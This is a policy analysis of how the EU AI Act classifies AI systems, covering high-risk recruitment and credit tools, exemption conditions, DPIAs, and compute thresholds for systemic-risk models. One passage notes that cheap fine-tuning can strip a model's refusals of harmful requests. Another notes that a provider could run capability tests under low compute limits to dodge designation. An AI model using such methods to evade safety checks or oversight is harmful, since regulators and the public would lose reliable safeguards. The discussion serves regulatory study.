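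This makes sense because human oversight is one of the requirements that the Act imposes on high-risk systems. If a provider could leave the high-risk class by promising that a person will check the results, it would escape the oversight rules by promising part of what they require, and nobody would test whether the check worked.

Human involvement matters for the filter because it can help a provider show that its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished.

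### Tools in several parts, and agents

Providers often sell recruitment software as a set of modules. Suppose one module turns CVs into a table, another compares the table with the job description, and a third writes to the best matches. If sold alone, the first module could probably use the filter, and so could the third if it only sent messages. But because the modules together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission would treat the set as a single high-risk system, and none of them could use the filter.

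An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of linked actions on its own, is high-risk if those actions together serve a purpose in Annex III, even if each one looks harmless. For example, an agent that an employer tells to fill a vacancy may search a database, read profiles, compare them and arrange interviews. Modules within the agent keep their exemption only if they are separable and do not feed results into the decision.

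The rule stops a provider from splitting a ranking tool into parts that look harmless. It is harder to apply when different companies sell the parts. An employer may buy a CV data extraction program from one company and a scoring model from another, then connect them. The scoring model is high-risk in any case, but the maker of the extraction program may never learn that the program's output is being used in a ranking. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on who is responsible for what along the supply chain.

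### The four conditions of the filter

A system that matches an entry in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3) and does not profile people. This exception does not apply to systems that are high-risk because of their connection to a regulated product. The European Commission says providers must read the conditions narrowly because they create an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

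Condition (a) covers a **narrow procedural task**, such as turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates. The Commission's examples include a system that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, and one that scans visa files, puts the pages into folders such as "identity documents" and marks exact duplicates. The exemption does not apply if the system evaluates the material, for example by labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" or by giving them a score, because this affects how the official sees the case.

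Under condition (b), the system must **improve the result of a completed human activity**, and it may refine that result but not replace it. The Commission accepts tools that flag contradictions in finished work or link its conclusions to the evidence. It rejects a tool that checks a person's decision and proposes a substantially different one. The Commission also says that an improvement should not change the rights or economic position of the people affected, which is difficult to reconcile with flagging errors. If a tool flags that a caseworker misread a date of birth, correcting the mistake may turn a refusal into an approval. The tool did not make the decision, so it can probably keep its exemption, but a provider would be wise to ensure that it only points to the error.

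Condition (c) covers systems that **detect decision-making patterns or departures from them**, such as a tool that flags when a teacher has marked one class more harshly than usual. It gives AI a larger role than the other conditions do, because a person may change the original decision after seeing the result. The Commission therefore requires that the human assessment be complete, that the system only compare it with earlier decisions, and that a person meaningfully review the result before anything changes. A system that derives criteria from past decisions and proposes a new outcome does not qualify.

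The last condition, (d), covers a **preparatory task** for the assessment, typically searching, indexing or linking files. The Commission would exempt a system that gives an official the legal provisions and internal guidelines relevant to a type of benefit claim, since this is general information. A system that recommended an outcome for a particular claim would be carrying out part of the assessment, so it would not meet this condition.

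A provider that relies on the filter to exempt its system must write down why the system matches an entry, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration, and providers no longer have to include a summary of their reasons. A provider that decides its system matches no entry has neither duty. This gives providers a motive to claim that a system is outside the list, rather than exempt, where both are arguable. The draft puts a tool that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording outside point 4(a), but it exempts a tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications. The public may therefore be able to find one of two similar products in the database but not the other.

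### Profiling closes the filter

A system that matches an entry in Annex III and profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is narrow. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance, reliability, health or behaviour. AI systems are always automated, so the provider only has to check whether the system uses personal data and whether it evaluates people.

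Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement about them. Assessing a shipping container's risk from its route and contents is not profiling either, because the evaluation concerns goods. The Commission considers a tool that looks for unusual recruitment decisions to be profiling people if it also evaluates the characteristics of the recruiters who made them, even though the tool might otherwise meet condition (c). A tool that audits past hiring with anonymised data, and assesses neither recruiters nor applicants, is exempt.

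The rule that systems that profile people are always high-risk can catch systems that do little harm. The draft exempts interview scheduling. But if a provider adds a feature that predicts which candidates will arrive late, so that the recruiter can leave a gap after their slots, the tool evaluates people's reliability from their personal data. That makes it high-risk, although the worst likely result is an awkward timetable. Most recruitment software that assesses candidates' suitability will also meet the definition of profiling, so for employers the exemption mainly covers administrative tools.

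### No separate look at the risk

Under the general rule in Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Commission says that a system qualifies only by meeting at least one of four conditions, with "no separate or independent assessment" of whether it poses a risk. A provider whose system meets none of them cannot avoid high-risk classification by proving that the system is safe, for instance by showing that it is unusually accurate.

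The rule also favours the provider, because a system that meets a condition may leave the high-risk class "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". The Commission gives the example of a system that flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant, which is a narrow procedural task. If the system wrongly flags a complete visa application, the applicant may miss a deadline, which is a serious harm.

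The Commission keeps some flexibility by also saying that providers must interpret the conditions in light of the requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome. An authority that objected to the form-checking system could argue that wrongly returning an application does influence its outcome. Regulators therefore still have to consider risk, but they do so by asking whether the system influences the outcome. This is easier to judge than harm in general, because they can examine what the system's output does in the procedure without estimating probabilities.

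### Classifying the ranking tool and a sorting tool

The CV-ranking tool is high-risk. It infers a ranking from its inputs, so it is an AI system, and its supplier sells it for recruitment, so it matches point 4(a). The filter does not exempt the tool, because it scores people, no person has assessed the applications beforehand, and its output is a specific recommendation about each candidate. Comparing CVs with a job description to predict suitability is also profiling, which alone would rule out the exemption.

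This analysis does not depend on how many people apply or how novel the software is, two of the points that made the GDPR's criteria hard to count. Every employer that buys the tool is using a high-risk system.

A tool that only sorts applications into fixed folders is harder to classify, because "sorting" can mean very different things. The European Commission's general page about the Act gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of high-risk AI, but its draft guidelines exempt a system that organises information from CVs in a searchable database. The table applies the draft guidelines to seven versions of such a tool.

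| What the tool does with applications | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Files each one under the vacancy the applicant named | Exempt | It evaluates nobody |
| Turns CVs into records that recruiters can search | Exempt | The draft contains this example |
| Translates degrees into standard categories | Exempt | The description carries no weight in the choice |
| Returns incomplete forms to applicants | Probably exempt | The draft accepts this for other applications |
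| Files CVs under "suitable" or "less suitable" | High-risk | It judges the candidates |
| Produces a shortlist from stored CVs using the recruiter's criteria | High-risk | The draft contains a similar example |
| Files CVs in folders that the ranking tool then scores | High-risk, together with the ranking tool | Their joint output influences the decision |

The second and sixth versions are similar. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for "five years' experience, fluent German" gets a list of people who match. The draft classifies as high-risk a recruitment agency's tool that searches the agency's own CV databases and other sources by years of experience or skills and generates a shortlist. The difference may be that the agency's tool identifies matching profiles itself, whereas a plain search returns whatever fits the words typed. Many search tools do something in between, such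 as listing the closest matches first. A supplier that wants to keep its exemption should display results in a neutral order, such as by date of application.

The Commission seems to have been unsure which condition this example meets. It describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task, which is condition (a), but cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks. Meeting one condition is enough for the exemption, so the outcome is the same, but a provider must name the condition it relies on when it documents and registers the exemption.

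### The credit score of a self-employed plumber

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. The European Commission accepts that sole traders are natural persons even when they act in business. But it considers that a system scoring the owner of a small business that is not a legal entity does not evaluate a natural person "when it uses only business or company data".

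The Commission's position in this example is hard to accept because it makes the classification depend on which data the system uses, whereas Annex III makes it depend on whom the system evaluates. A self-employed plumber who borrows €15,000 for a van owes the money personally, since the business is not a separate legal entity. A score based on the plumber's invoices and business account is therefore still a score of the plumber. Many sole traders also use one bank account for both business and household spending, so a provider that promises to use only business data may be unable to keep that promise.

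The example also fits badly with the Commission's treatment of recruitment. A platform that ranks the same plumber for consumers is high-risk because its ranking affects the plumber's livelihood, but a bank's refusal of the van loan may affect that livelihood just as much.

In a related example, a company's owner offers personal backing for its loan. The Commission says that assessing the owner also falls outside point 5(b), because the company is the primary beneficiary of the credit. This exclusion is easier to defend, since a company is a separate legal person and the area concerns access to essential services, which a business loan arguably is not. But point 5(b) does not make coverage depend on who benefits from the credit, and an owner with a poor score may lose the business. The Commission says elsewhere that a system that evaluates people is covered even if it also assesses companies.

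The GDPR is clearer for the lender. Information about an identifiable sole trader is personal data, and a bank's credit check meets at least two of the nine criteria. A lender would therefore normally need a DPIA even for a tool that, on the Commission's reading, the provider need not treat as high-risk. The draft example does not prove that the tool is harmless, and providers that rely on it risk a court reading the entry literally.

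### How often classification was unclear

Before legislators settled the text, the Commission and an outside group estimated what share of AI systems would be high-risk. The Commission's impact assessment for its 2021 proposal put the share at 5% to 15%. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in companies and published the results in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not determine whether the remaining 40% were.

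The high-risk share in that sample was between 18% and 58%, so even the lowest figure was above the Commission's range. The sample came from business functions such as personnel and finance and did not represent all AI systems, so it cannot refute the Commission's estimate. The 40% is more useful because it measures how often people who worked with the text in detail could not apply it.

The study is now mostly of historical interest because it predates the final Act, the current filter and the draft guidelines. Most of its unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The Omnibus has since defined a safety function, and the draft guidelines have a chapter on each of the other three areas. For recruitment alone, the guidelines list 20 practical examples, of which nine are high-risk, six fall outside the entry and five are exempt. A repeat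 of the study would probably find fewer unclear cases among ordinary recruitment tools.

The draft's difficulties suggest that doubt will persist about general-purpose assistants, search tools that rank their results and credit scores for sole traders. These were either rarely discussed in the debates of 2021 or seemed too minor to settle. Because they are common products, a few unclear questions could affect a large share of systems.

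### How far the comparison with DPIAs holds

Data protection and AI regulators both turn a vague idea of high risk into a list with examples, and both have organisations classify their own cases first. The record of data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) is therefore a useful guide to how people read such lists, but it is less reliable on three other points.

The GDPR has a general test that catches what a national list omits, but the AI Act has no equivalent for Annex III. This helps to explain why the Commission interprets the entries broadly and the exemptions narrowly, and why it treats high-risk uses as part of a general assistant's purpose unless the provider has excluded them. Interpretation has to cover some of what a general test would catch, but no reading of "recruitment" will cover a use in an area that Annex III does not mention.

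Being overcautious also has heavier consequences under the AI Act. A controller that carries out an unnecessary DPIA loses some days of work, which is why the Working Party could advise doing one in case of doubt. A provider that classifies its system as high-risk must set up risk management, meet data quality standards, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight, test accuracy and cybersecurity, and complete a conformity assessment. For a small supplier, these requirements may determine whether the product goes on sale. Following the same advice would therefore be expensive for AI providers, and they have a much stronger incentive to seek an exemption than controllers had under the DPIA lists.

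Finally, an employer deciding whether it needs a DPIA knows its own applicants and recruiters, whereas a supplier classifies a product for customers it has never met, based on its own description of the product. A single classification for 500 customers avoids much duplicated work and gives them all the same answer. But if the supplier wrongly classifies the product as not high-risk, all 500 employers use it without the required safeguards. If they each decided separately about a DPIA, they would probably not all make the same mistake. The supplier also benefits from a lighter classification in every sale. Market surveillance authorities can correct a wrong classification, but they must first notice it.

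### What the employer still has to assess

An employer that buys the CV-ranking tool must still carry out its own DPIA, however the supplier classifies the tool, because the employer controls the applicants' data and meets several of the nine criteria. The AI Act helps by requiring providers of high-risk systems to tell deployers how the system performs and where it fails, and deployers must use this information in their DPIAs. If the supplier wrongly relies on the filter, the employer loses that information but must still carry out the DPIA. The European Commission encourages buyers to check the EU database for exempted systems, which would at least show the employer that the supplier had claimed an exemption.

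Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act. The assessment describes how the organisation will use the system, who may be harmed and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. It is required of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses software to rank applicants for nursing posts will therefore need an assessment, while a supermarket chain with the same software will not, although its applicants face the same risk of an unfair score.

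The two assessments overlap, and the Omnibus now allows a deployer to refer to its DPIA, or copy parts of it, in the fundamental rights assessment. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment until 15 January 2027. From 2 December 2027, deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the market surveillance authority. A regulator will therefore receive a public hospital's assessment of its ranking tool without asking, whereas regulators normally have to request a DPIA.

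An exempt system can also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The tool that files applications in fixed folders is not high-risk, so it doesn't require a fundamental rights assessment. But a retailer that uses it on 30,000 applications a year meets two of the criteria for a DPIA, because it processes data on a large scale and the data is about people in a weak position. The retailer would have to carry out a DPIA or record why the risk is low.

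Organisations therefore have to ask separately whether they need a DPIA and whether they need a fundamental rights assessment. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form on a Catalan website, covers the first question in about five pages and the second in two. The second takes less space because the deployer mostly has to look up the system's class and its own status, and the supplier has already done the harder part.

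## How AI models are designated as posing systemic risk

The CV-ranking tool may be built on a general-purpose AI model that its supplier rents from a larger company. That model is classified separately, whatever its customers use it for. If it counts as posing systemic risk, the company that trained it must test it for large-scale dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

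The AI Act classifies models as posing systemic risk mainly by the amount of computation, or "compute", used to train them, and presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). This threshold is in the law itself, whereas in data protection the EDPB made three national authorities delete their figures for "large scale". A company can usually tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. It is harder to say whether the threshold still identifies the right models, because developers need less compute every year to reach the same capability.

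### Two routes in Article 51

Under the Act's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the models. The market impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Classification depends on this comparison with other models, although most of the definition concerns harm.

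The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The 10^25 figure belongs to point (a), where it is used in place of the technical tools. The Commission must update the figure and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary, using delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

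Read literally, point (a) also covers some models below 10^25 FLOP. If a developer matched the world's best models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would have high-impact capabilities, and the developer would have to notify the European Commission. The Commission reads the duty more narrowly in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Until it adopts a delegated act, developers have to notify it only if they pass the compute figure or heavily modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission adds, in its answers to common questions, that it does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the safety duties unless it has designated their model.

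Under this reading, small developers don't have to compare their model with the world's best. But it also means that providers only have to check whether the presumption applies, although it was meant as a shortcut. The AI Act has a general test for models, as the GDPR has for unlisted processing, but a provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can ignore it until the Commission acts.

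### Notifying the Commission before training

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement or the provider learns that it will. Because developers plan large training runs months ahead and reserve the computers in advance, the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before they start pre-training, the main training run on a very large body of data. A provider whose estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations notifies the Commission then. A provider with a lower estimate must track its compute throughout the model's life, in case the total later passes that threshold.

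In its notification, the provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it reached that figure. The provider may also argue that its model is an exception, but its duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The duties then date from when the model qualified.

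One way to estimate compute is from the hardware. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice, and by the training time. Suppose that a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and uses them at 35% of their peak:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^18) ≈ 2.86 million seconds ≈ 33 days

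If the company has booked the chips for 60 days, it can expect to use about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if it makes this estimate only on the day training starts, the Commission should receive the notification at least 19 days before the model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The table shows how long the same chips would take to reach the main thresholds.

| Compute | What it marks | Time on 10,000 chips |
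|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | The Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model | 8 hours |
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Modifying a systemic-risk model whose original compute is unknown | 11 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | 33 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | "Frontier" models under the laws of California and New York | 331 days |

Both American laws set their thresholds at ten times the European figure. The largest developers can reach that level quickly, since 100,000 such chips would take only 33 days.

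### What counts towards the total

The total includes every activity meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by software), according to the passage of the Act reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. If the company in the example trains for 28 days and uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, it does not have to notify the Commission. If it then uses 20% more compute on fine-tuning and private synthetic data, the total reaches 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and it must notify the Commission.

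The second method of estimation works from the model's design. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is six FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

A provider may choose either method. The two can give different results for the same training run, since one counts the computation the chips performed and the other estimates how much the training should have needed.

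The compute a provider spends on generating synthetic data counts towards a model's total unless the data are publicly accessible, but the European Commission does not require the provider to add the compute used to train the "parent" model that generated the data. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the original model's compute does count when a provider makes a smaller version by distilling it (training a small model to imitate it) or quantising it (storing its numbers less precisely).

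These two rules are hard to separate in practice, because developers often distil a model by having it write training data. For example, a small model might use 10^24 FLOP to learn from the answers of a parent model that needed 5 × 10^25. The small model is far above the threshold if this counts as distillation, but far below it if this counts as training on synthetic data. A competitor that buys access to the parent and trains on its answers would have good reason to choose the second description, although the Commission's concern about highly capable models is the same in both cases.

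The Commission also had to decide when two versions are the same model. In its guidelines, it treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, from the start of that run until the model is no longer in use. An improved version marketed as a new model under a new name can therefore still legally be the old one. The Commission concedes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether it is. This also affects deadlines, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and a version released today may get the same grace period if it comes from an old enough pre-training run.

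The rules apply to models on the EU market. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market at least when it is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that keeps a very capable model only for its own research therefore seems to have no duties for it, even though someone could steal it or an employee could misuse it.

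### Which models are general-purpose at all

A model can pose systemic risk in the legal sense only if it is general-purpose. The European Commission considered it unworkable to list the tasks such a model must be able to perform, so it used compute again. Its indicator is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

The Commission's consultation draft proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised the figure tenfold three months later, explaining that the examples between the two figures were mostly research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not think representative of the models the law should cover.

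Like the two-criteria rule for data protection impact assessments, the indicator allows exceptions both ways. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, because it does one thing. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose if it is widely capable. The Commission gives several examples of specialised models that don't qualify, including models that sharpen images, play chess or compose music, but no example of a small model that does, so developers of small but versatile models will find little help there.

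### Modifying somebody else's model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

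The supplier of the CV-ranking tool will almost never reach that level, because fine-tuning a model on a few hundred thousand CVs takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that it is meant mainly for the future.

The Commission set the limit as a proportion of the original model's training compute because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model. But a modifier may not know the original figure, which many developers keep secret. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 for others. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier that knows the figure may use up to 2 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, while one that neither knows nor can estimate it may use only 3.3 × 10^24, a sixth as much.

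A more serious weakness is that small modifications can be dangerous. Fine-tuning that uses fairly little compute can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, which changes what its users can do with it far more than a large run that improves its Portuguese. The Commission's general principle, a significant change in systemic risk, would cover this case, but its indicator would not, so a modifier that looks only at the indicator will conclude that it has no duties.

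### Designation with the Annex XIII criteria

Under Article 52(4) of the Act, the Commission may designate a model that does not pass 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, and its alert gives its reasons for suspecting that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision.

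The Commission must take seven criteria into account, which Springlex's *Annex XIII* reproduces from the EU's Official Journal:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- the compute used for training, or an indication of it from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
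- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

The list doesn't weight the criteria or set how many a model must meet. This matters less than it did for the nine data-protection criteria, because a single body applies the list and has to give its reasons. Some criteria can also conflict. A model with modest abilities may have 12,000 business customers, while a small model trained on biological sequences may have a dangerous capability but only forty users. Article 51 allows designation for equivalent "capabilities or an impact", so the Commission could designate either model.

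The fifth criterion has become more important as companies use models as agents. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it is designated. The Commission can therefore designate a model of ordinary size whose developer has trained it to work for hours without supervision.

This route works only if the Commission notices the model. Providers of models below 10^25 do not notify it, so it depends on other sources. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Those companies may be the best source, since they use the model every day and compare it with rival models before buying.

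### No public list so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced the designation of any model, above or below the threshold.

The AI Office nevertheless knows of some systemic-risk models. Providers have had to notify it of them since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission says that it has received information from providers and held technical discussions about their safety measures. Mätzler reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. To send those questions, officials must have decided which providers belonged in that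 group.

The law lets the Commission protect trade secrets in the list, which could justify leaving out compute figures but is a weak reason for withholding the names of models that anyone can buy. Without the list, the supplier of the CV-ranking tool cannot look up whether the model beneath its product is classified as posing systemic risk, and researchers cannot point out missing models. Data-protection authorities had to publish their lists, so critics could compare them and find the gaps, but the classification of models has had no such scrutiny.

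The threshold has not changed either. The Commission's online text of Article 51, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still gives 10^25 FLOP, even though legislators revised much of the rest of the Act. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre, an in-house scientific service, coordinated a pool of experts on how to classify general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) announced six reports from that work, including one on compute thresholds and one on a framework for categorising models. No delegated act appears to have followed.

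### The case for counting compute

Compute is a practical measure because a developer has to budget for chips and electricity, and so knows the figure before the model exists. A model's ability to plan a cyberattack and its number of users can only be measured once it is finished. The Commission can therefore start asking about safety during training, when the developer can still easily change its plans.

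The European Commission adds that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number that is fairly easy to estimate. One number also leaves less to dispute than nine criteria. Lawyers can disagree about whether job applicants are "vulnerable", but not about whether 2.3 × 10^25 is more than 10^25. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold also excludes most small firms and universities without a specific exemption.

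*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a research paper, makes the best-developed argument for using compute as a first filter that triggers notification and closer scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments. It argues that the results of this scrutiny, not the compute figure, should decide which safety measures a developer must take. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and add other measures. The EU's rules go a little further, because passing 10^25 FLOP brings the full set of duties at once, but what a provider must do about a risk still depends on what its assessment finds.

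The amount of compute used to train a model is harder to dispute inside the company than outside it. Suppose a journalist learns that a company trained a model on 10,000 chips for 35 days, but not how efficiently it used them. The run would have used 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 25% of peak speed and 1.4 × 10^25 at 45%, so the journalist cannot tell whether the company should have notified the Commission. Regulators therefore need the power to demand the company's records, and the AI Office now has that power.

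### What efficiency gains do to a fixed figure

The argument against classifying models by compute is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early OpenAI study of this trend, found that the compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It halved every 16 months.

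More recent estimates for general AI models are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. It uses a statistical method to place many benchmarks, and the models tested on them, on a single scale, so that models from different years can be compared even if they never took the same tests.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of 216 in three years, so a model that once needed 10^25 FLOP needs about 5 × 10^22. That is below the indicator for a general-purpose model, let alone one with systemic risk. In the 28 months since the AI Act entered into force, the same rate would have reduced 10^25 to about 1.5 × 10^23. At the older rate of 1.7 times a year, the compute needed falls only about fivefold in three years, to 2 × 10^24.

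The sixfold figure is an average, and it is risky to apply across such a wide range because some improvements work only in large models and a small model can store only so much knowledge. But the direction is not in doubt. A 2026 forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress, though that is one writer's guess.

### Too many models or too few

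Whether efficiency gains make the European threshold miss dangerous models depends on what the threshold is for. In its guidelines, the European Commission says it expects the level required for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as models improve. If, by 2027, developers can match the best model of 2024 with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, their models will not be among the most advanced, so on this reading the definition does not cover them and the threshold does not need to catch them.

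The reading makes sense for some risks. If many companies have a capability, defenders have it too, and software firms can use it to find and fix their own flaws. The reading makes much less sense for help with biological weapons. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen stays just as dangerous after better models appear, and more people can have one as training gets cheaper. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions public health and safety but ties both to the most advanced models, so it does not fit this case well. The Commission could still designate such a model, since Article 51 also covers models with an equivalent impact, but it would have to argue that a model far behind the best has an impact equal to theirs.

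The threshold also includes too many models, judged by its own definition. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Few of those can be among the most advanced in the world at the same time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, similarly concluded that regulators using compute thresholds will have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. It added that its projections probably undercount the models above an ageing threshold, because developers publish less about models that are no longer remarkable.

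Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would shorten the list but exempt any model that matches the best ones with less compute. Lowering it would catch efficient models but add hundreds of ordinary ones. No single threshold avoids both problems, because models trained with the same compute now differ so much in ability.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would include about 14 to 16 new models a year, a number that would stay fairly stable until 2028. This fits the Act's definition much better than a fixed figure. But developers keep the size of their largest runs secret, so a company planning a run could not know whether it would be covered unless the AI Office published a figure, perhaps once a year. If the best models come from training runs well below the largest, a moving threshold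 would miss them too.

### Capability tests, users and company size

The obvious alternative to a compute threshold is to test what models can do. The Act already treats compute as a substitute for such tests. A single capability scale like the one Ho and colleagues built could show how far each model is behind the most capable one. The Commission could then classify every model within a set distance of the leader as posing systemic risk, however little compute its developer used.

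Developers can test a model's capabilities properly only after training, when the money is already spent. The results also depend on how much compute the tester allows. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limits on how much compute AI agents could use on a task changed how capable they appeared, which tasks they could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A provider that wanted to avoid designation could therefore test its model with a low compute limit and truthfully report a modest score. To prevent this, regulators would have to set the compute limit along with the threshold score, and revise both as running models becomes cheaper.

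Capability testing also requires staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36, according to a July 2026 news report, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the number of models above 10^25 reaches Kumar and Manning's forecast, each staff member would have three to eight models to evaluate, not counting the smaller models that capability tests are supposed to find. Even if providers ran the tests and the office checked a sample, the office would need a quick way to decide which models to test first, and compute is the obvious candidate.

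The number of users is easier to count. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses it to place extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User numbers are a useful measure for harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation or errors that many people copy. They are a poor guide to misuse by a few people, and they cannot be used to classify a model before its release. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often don't know how many people use them.

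Developer size is even simpler to measure, because companies already report their revenue. California's law uses both measures. It defines a frontier model by the 10^26 figure and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects start-ups from rules they could not afford to follow. It also exempts a small, well-funded laboratory from those duties if it trains an excellent model before it has any customers, and efficiency gains make that case more likely each year. In the EU, a provider's revenue affects the maximum fine but not whether its model is classified as posing systemic risk.

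The Commission can keep 10^25 FLOP as the point at which a provider must notify it, which is a small burden for the provider, and also add benchmarks by delegated act to cover efficient models below that point. The Act has allowed this from the start. Annex XIII already includes a simple measure of reach, the presumption based on 10,000 business users. Until the Commission adds benchmarks, it can cover a model that matches the best models with less compute only by designating it individually, and it does not seem to have done so yet.

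## How a classification is challenged, and by whom

Companies that dispute a classification argue that the label is too strict for their product, while job applicants and campaign groups argue that a label is missing. Either side needs a decision to contest and some knowledge of the reasons for it. A model provider that the Commission has individually designated has both, but an applicant whose CV a ranking tool placed 60th usually has neither.

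### Controllers that dispute a list entry

Controllers rarely have reason to challenge a national blacklist entry that covers their processing, because a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) usually costs less than a lawsuit. Courts therefore seem to have had few chances to decide how binding the lists are.

A listing can be disputed even though Article 35(4) of the GDPR treats listed processing as "subject to the requirement" for a DPIA. That requirement comes from the general test in Article 35(1), and an authority has no power to extend it. The lists also vary in form. Austria's authority issued its list as a binding ordinance, while Poland's published its list as an announcement in the official gazette.

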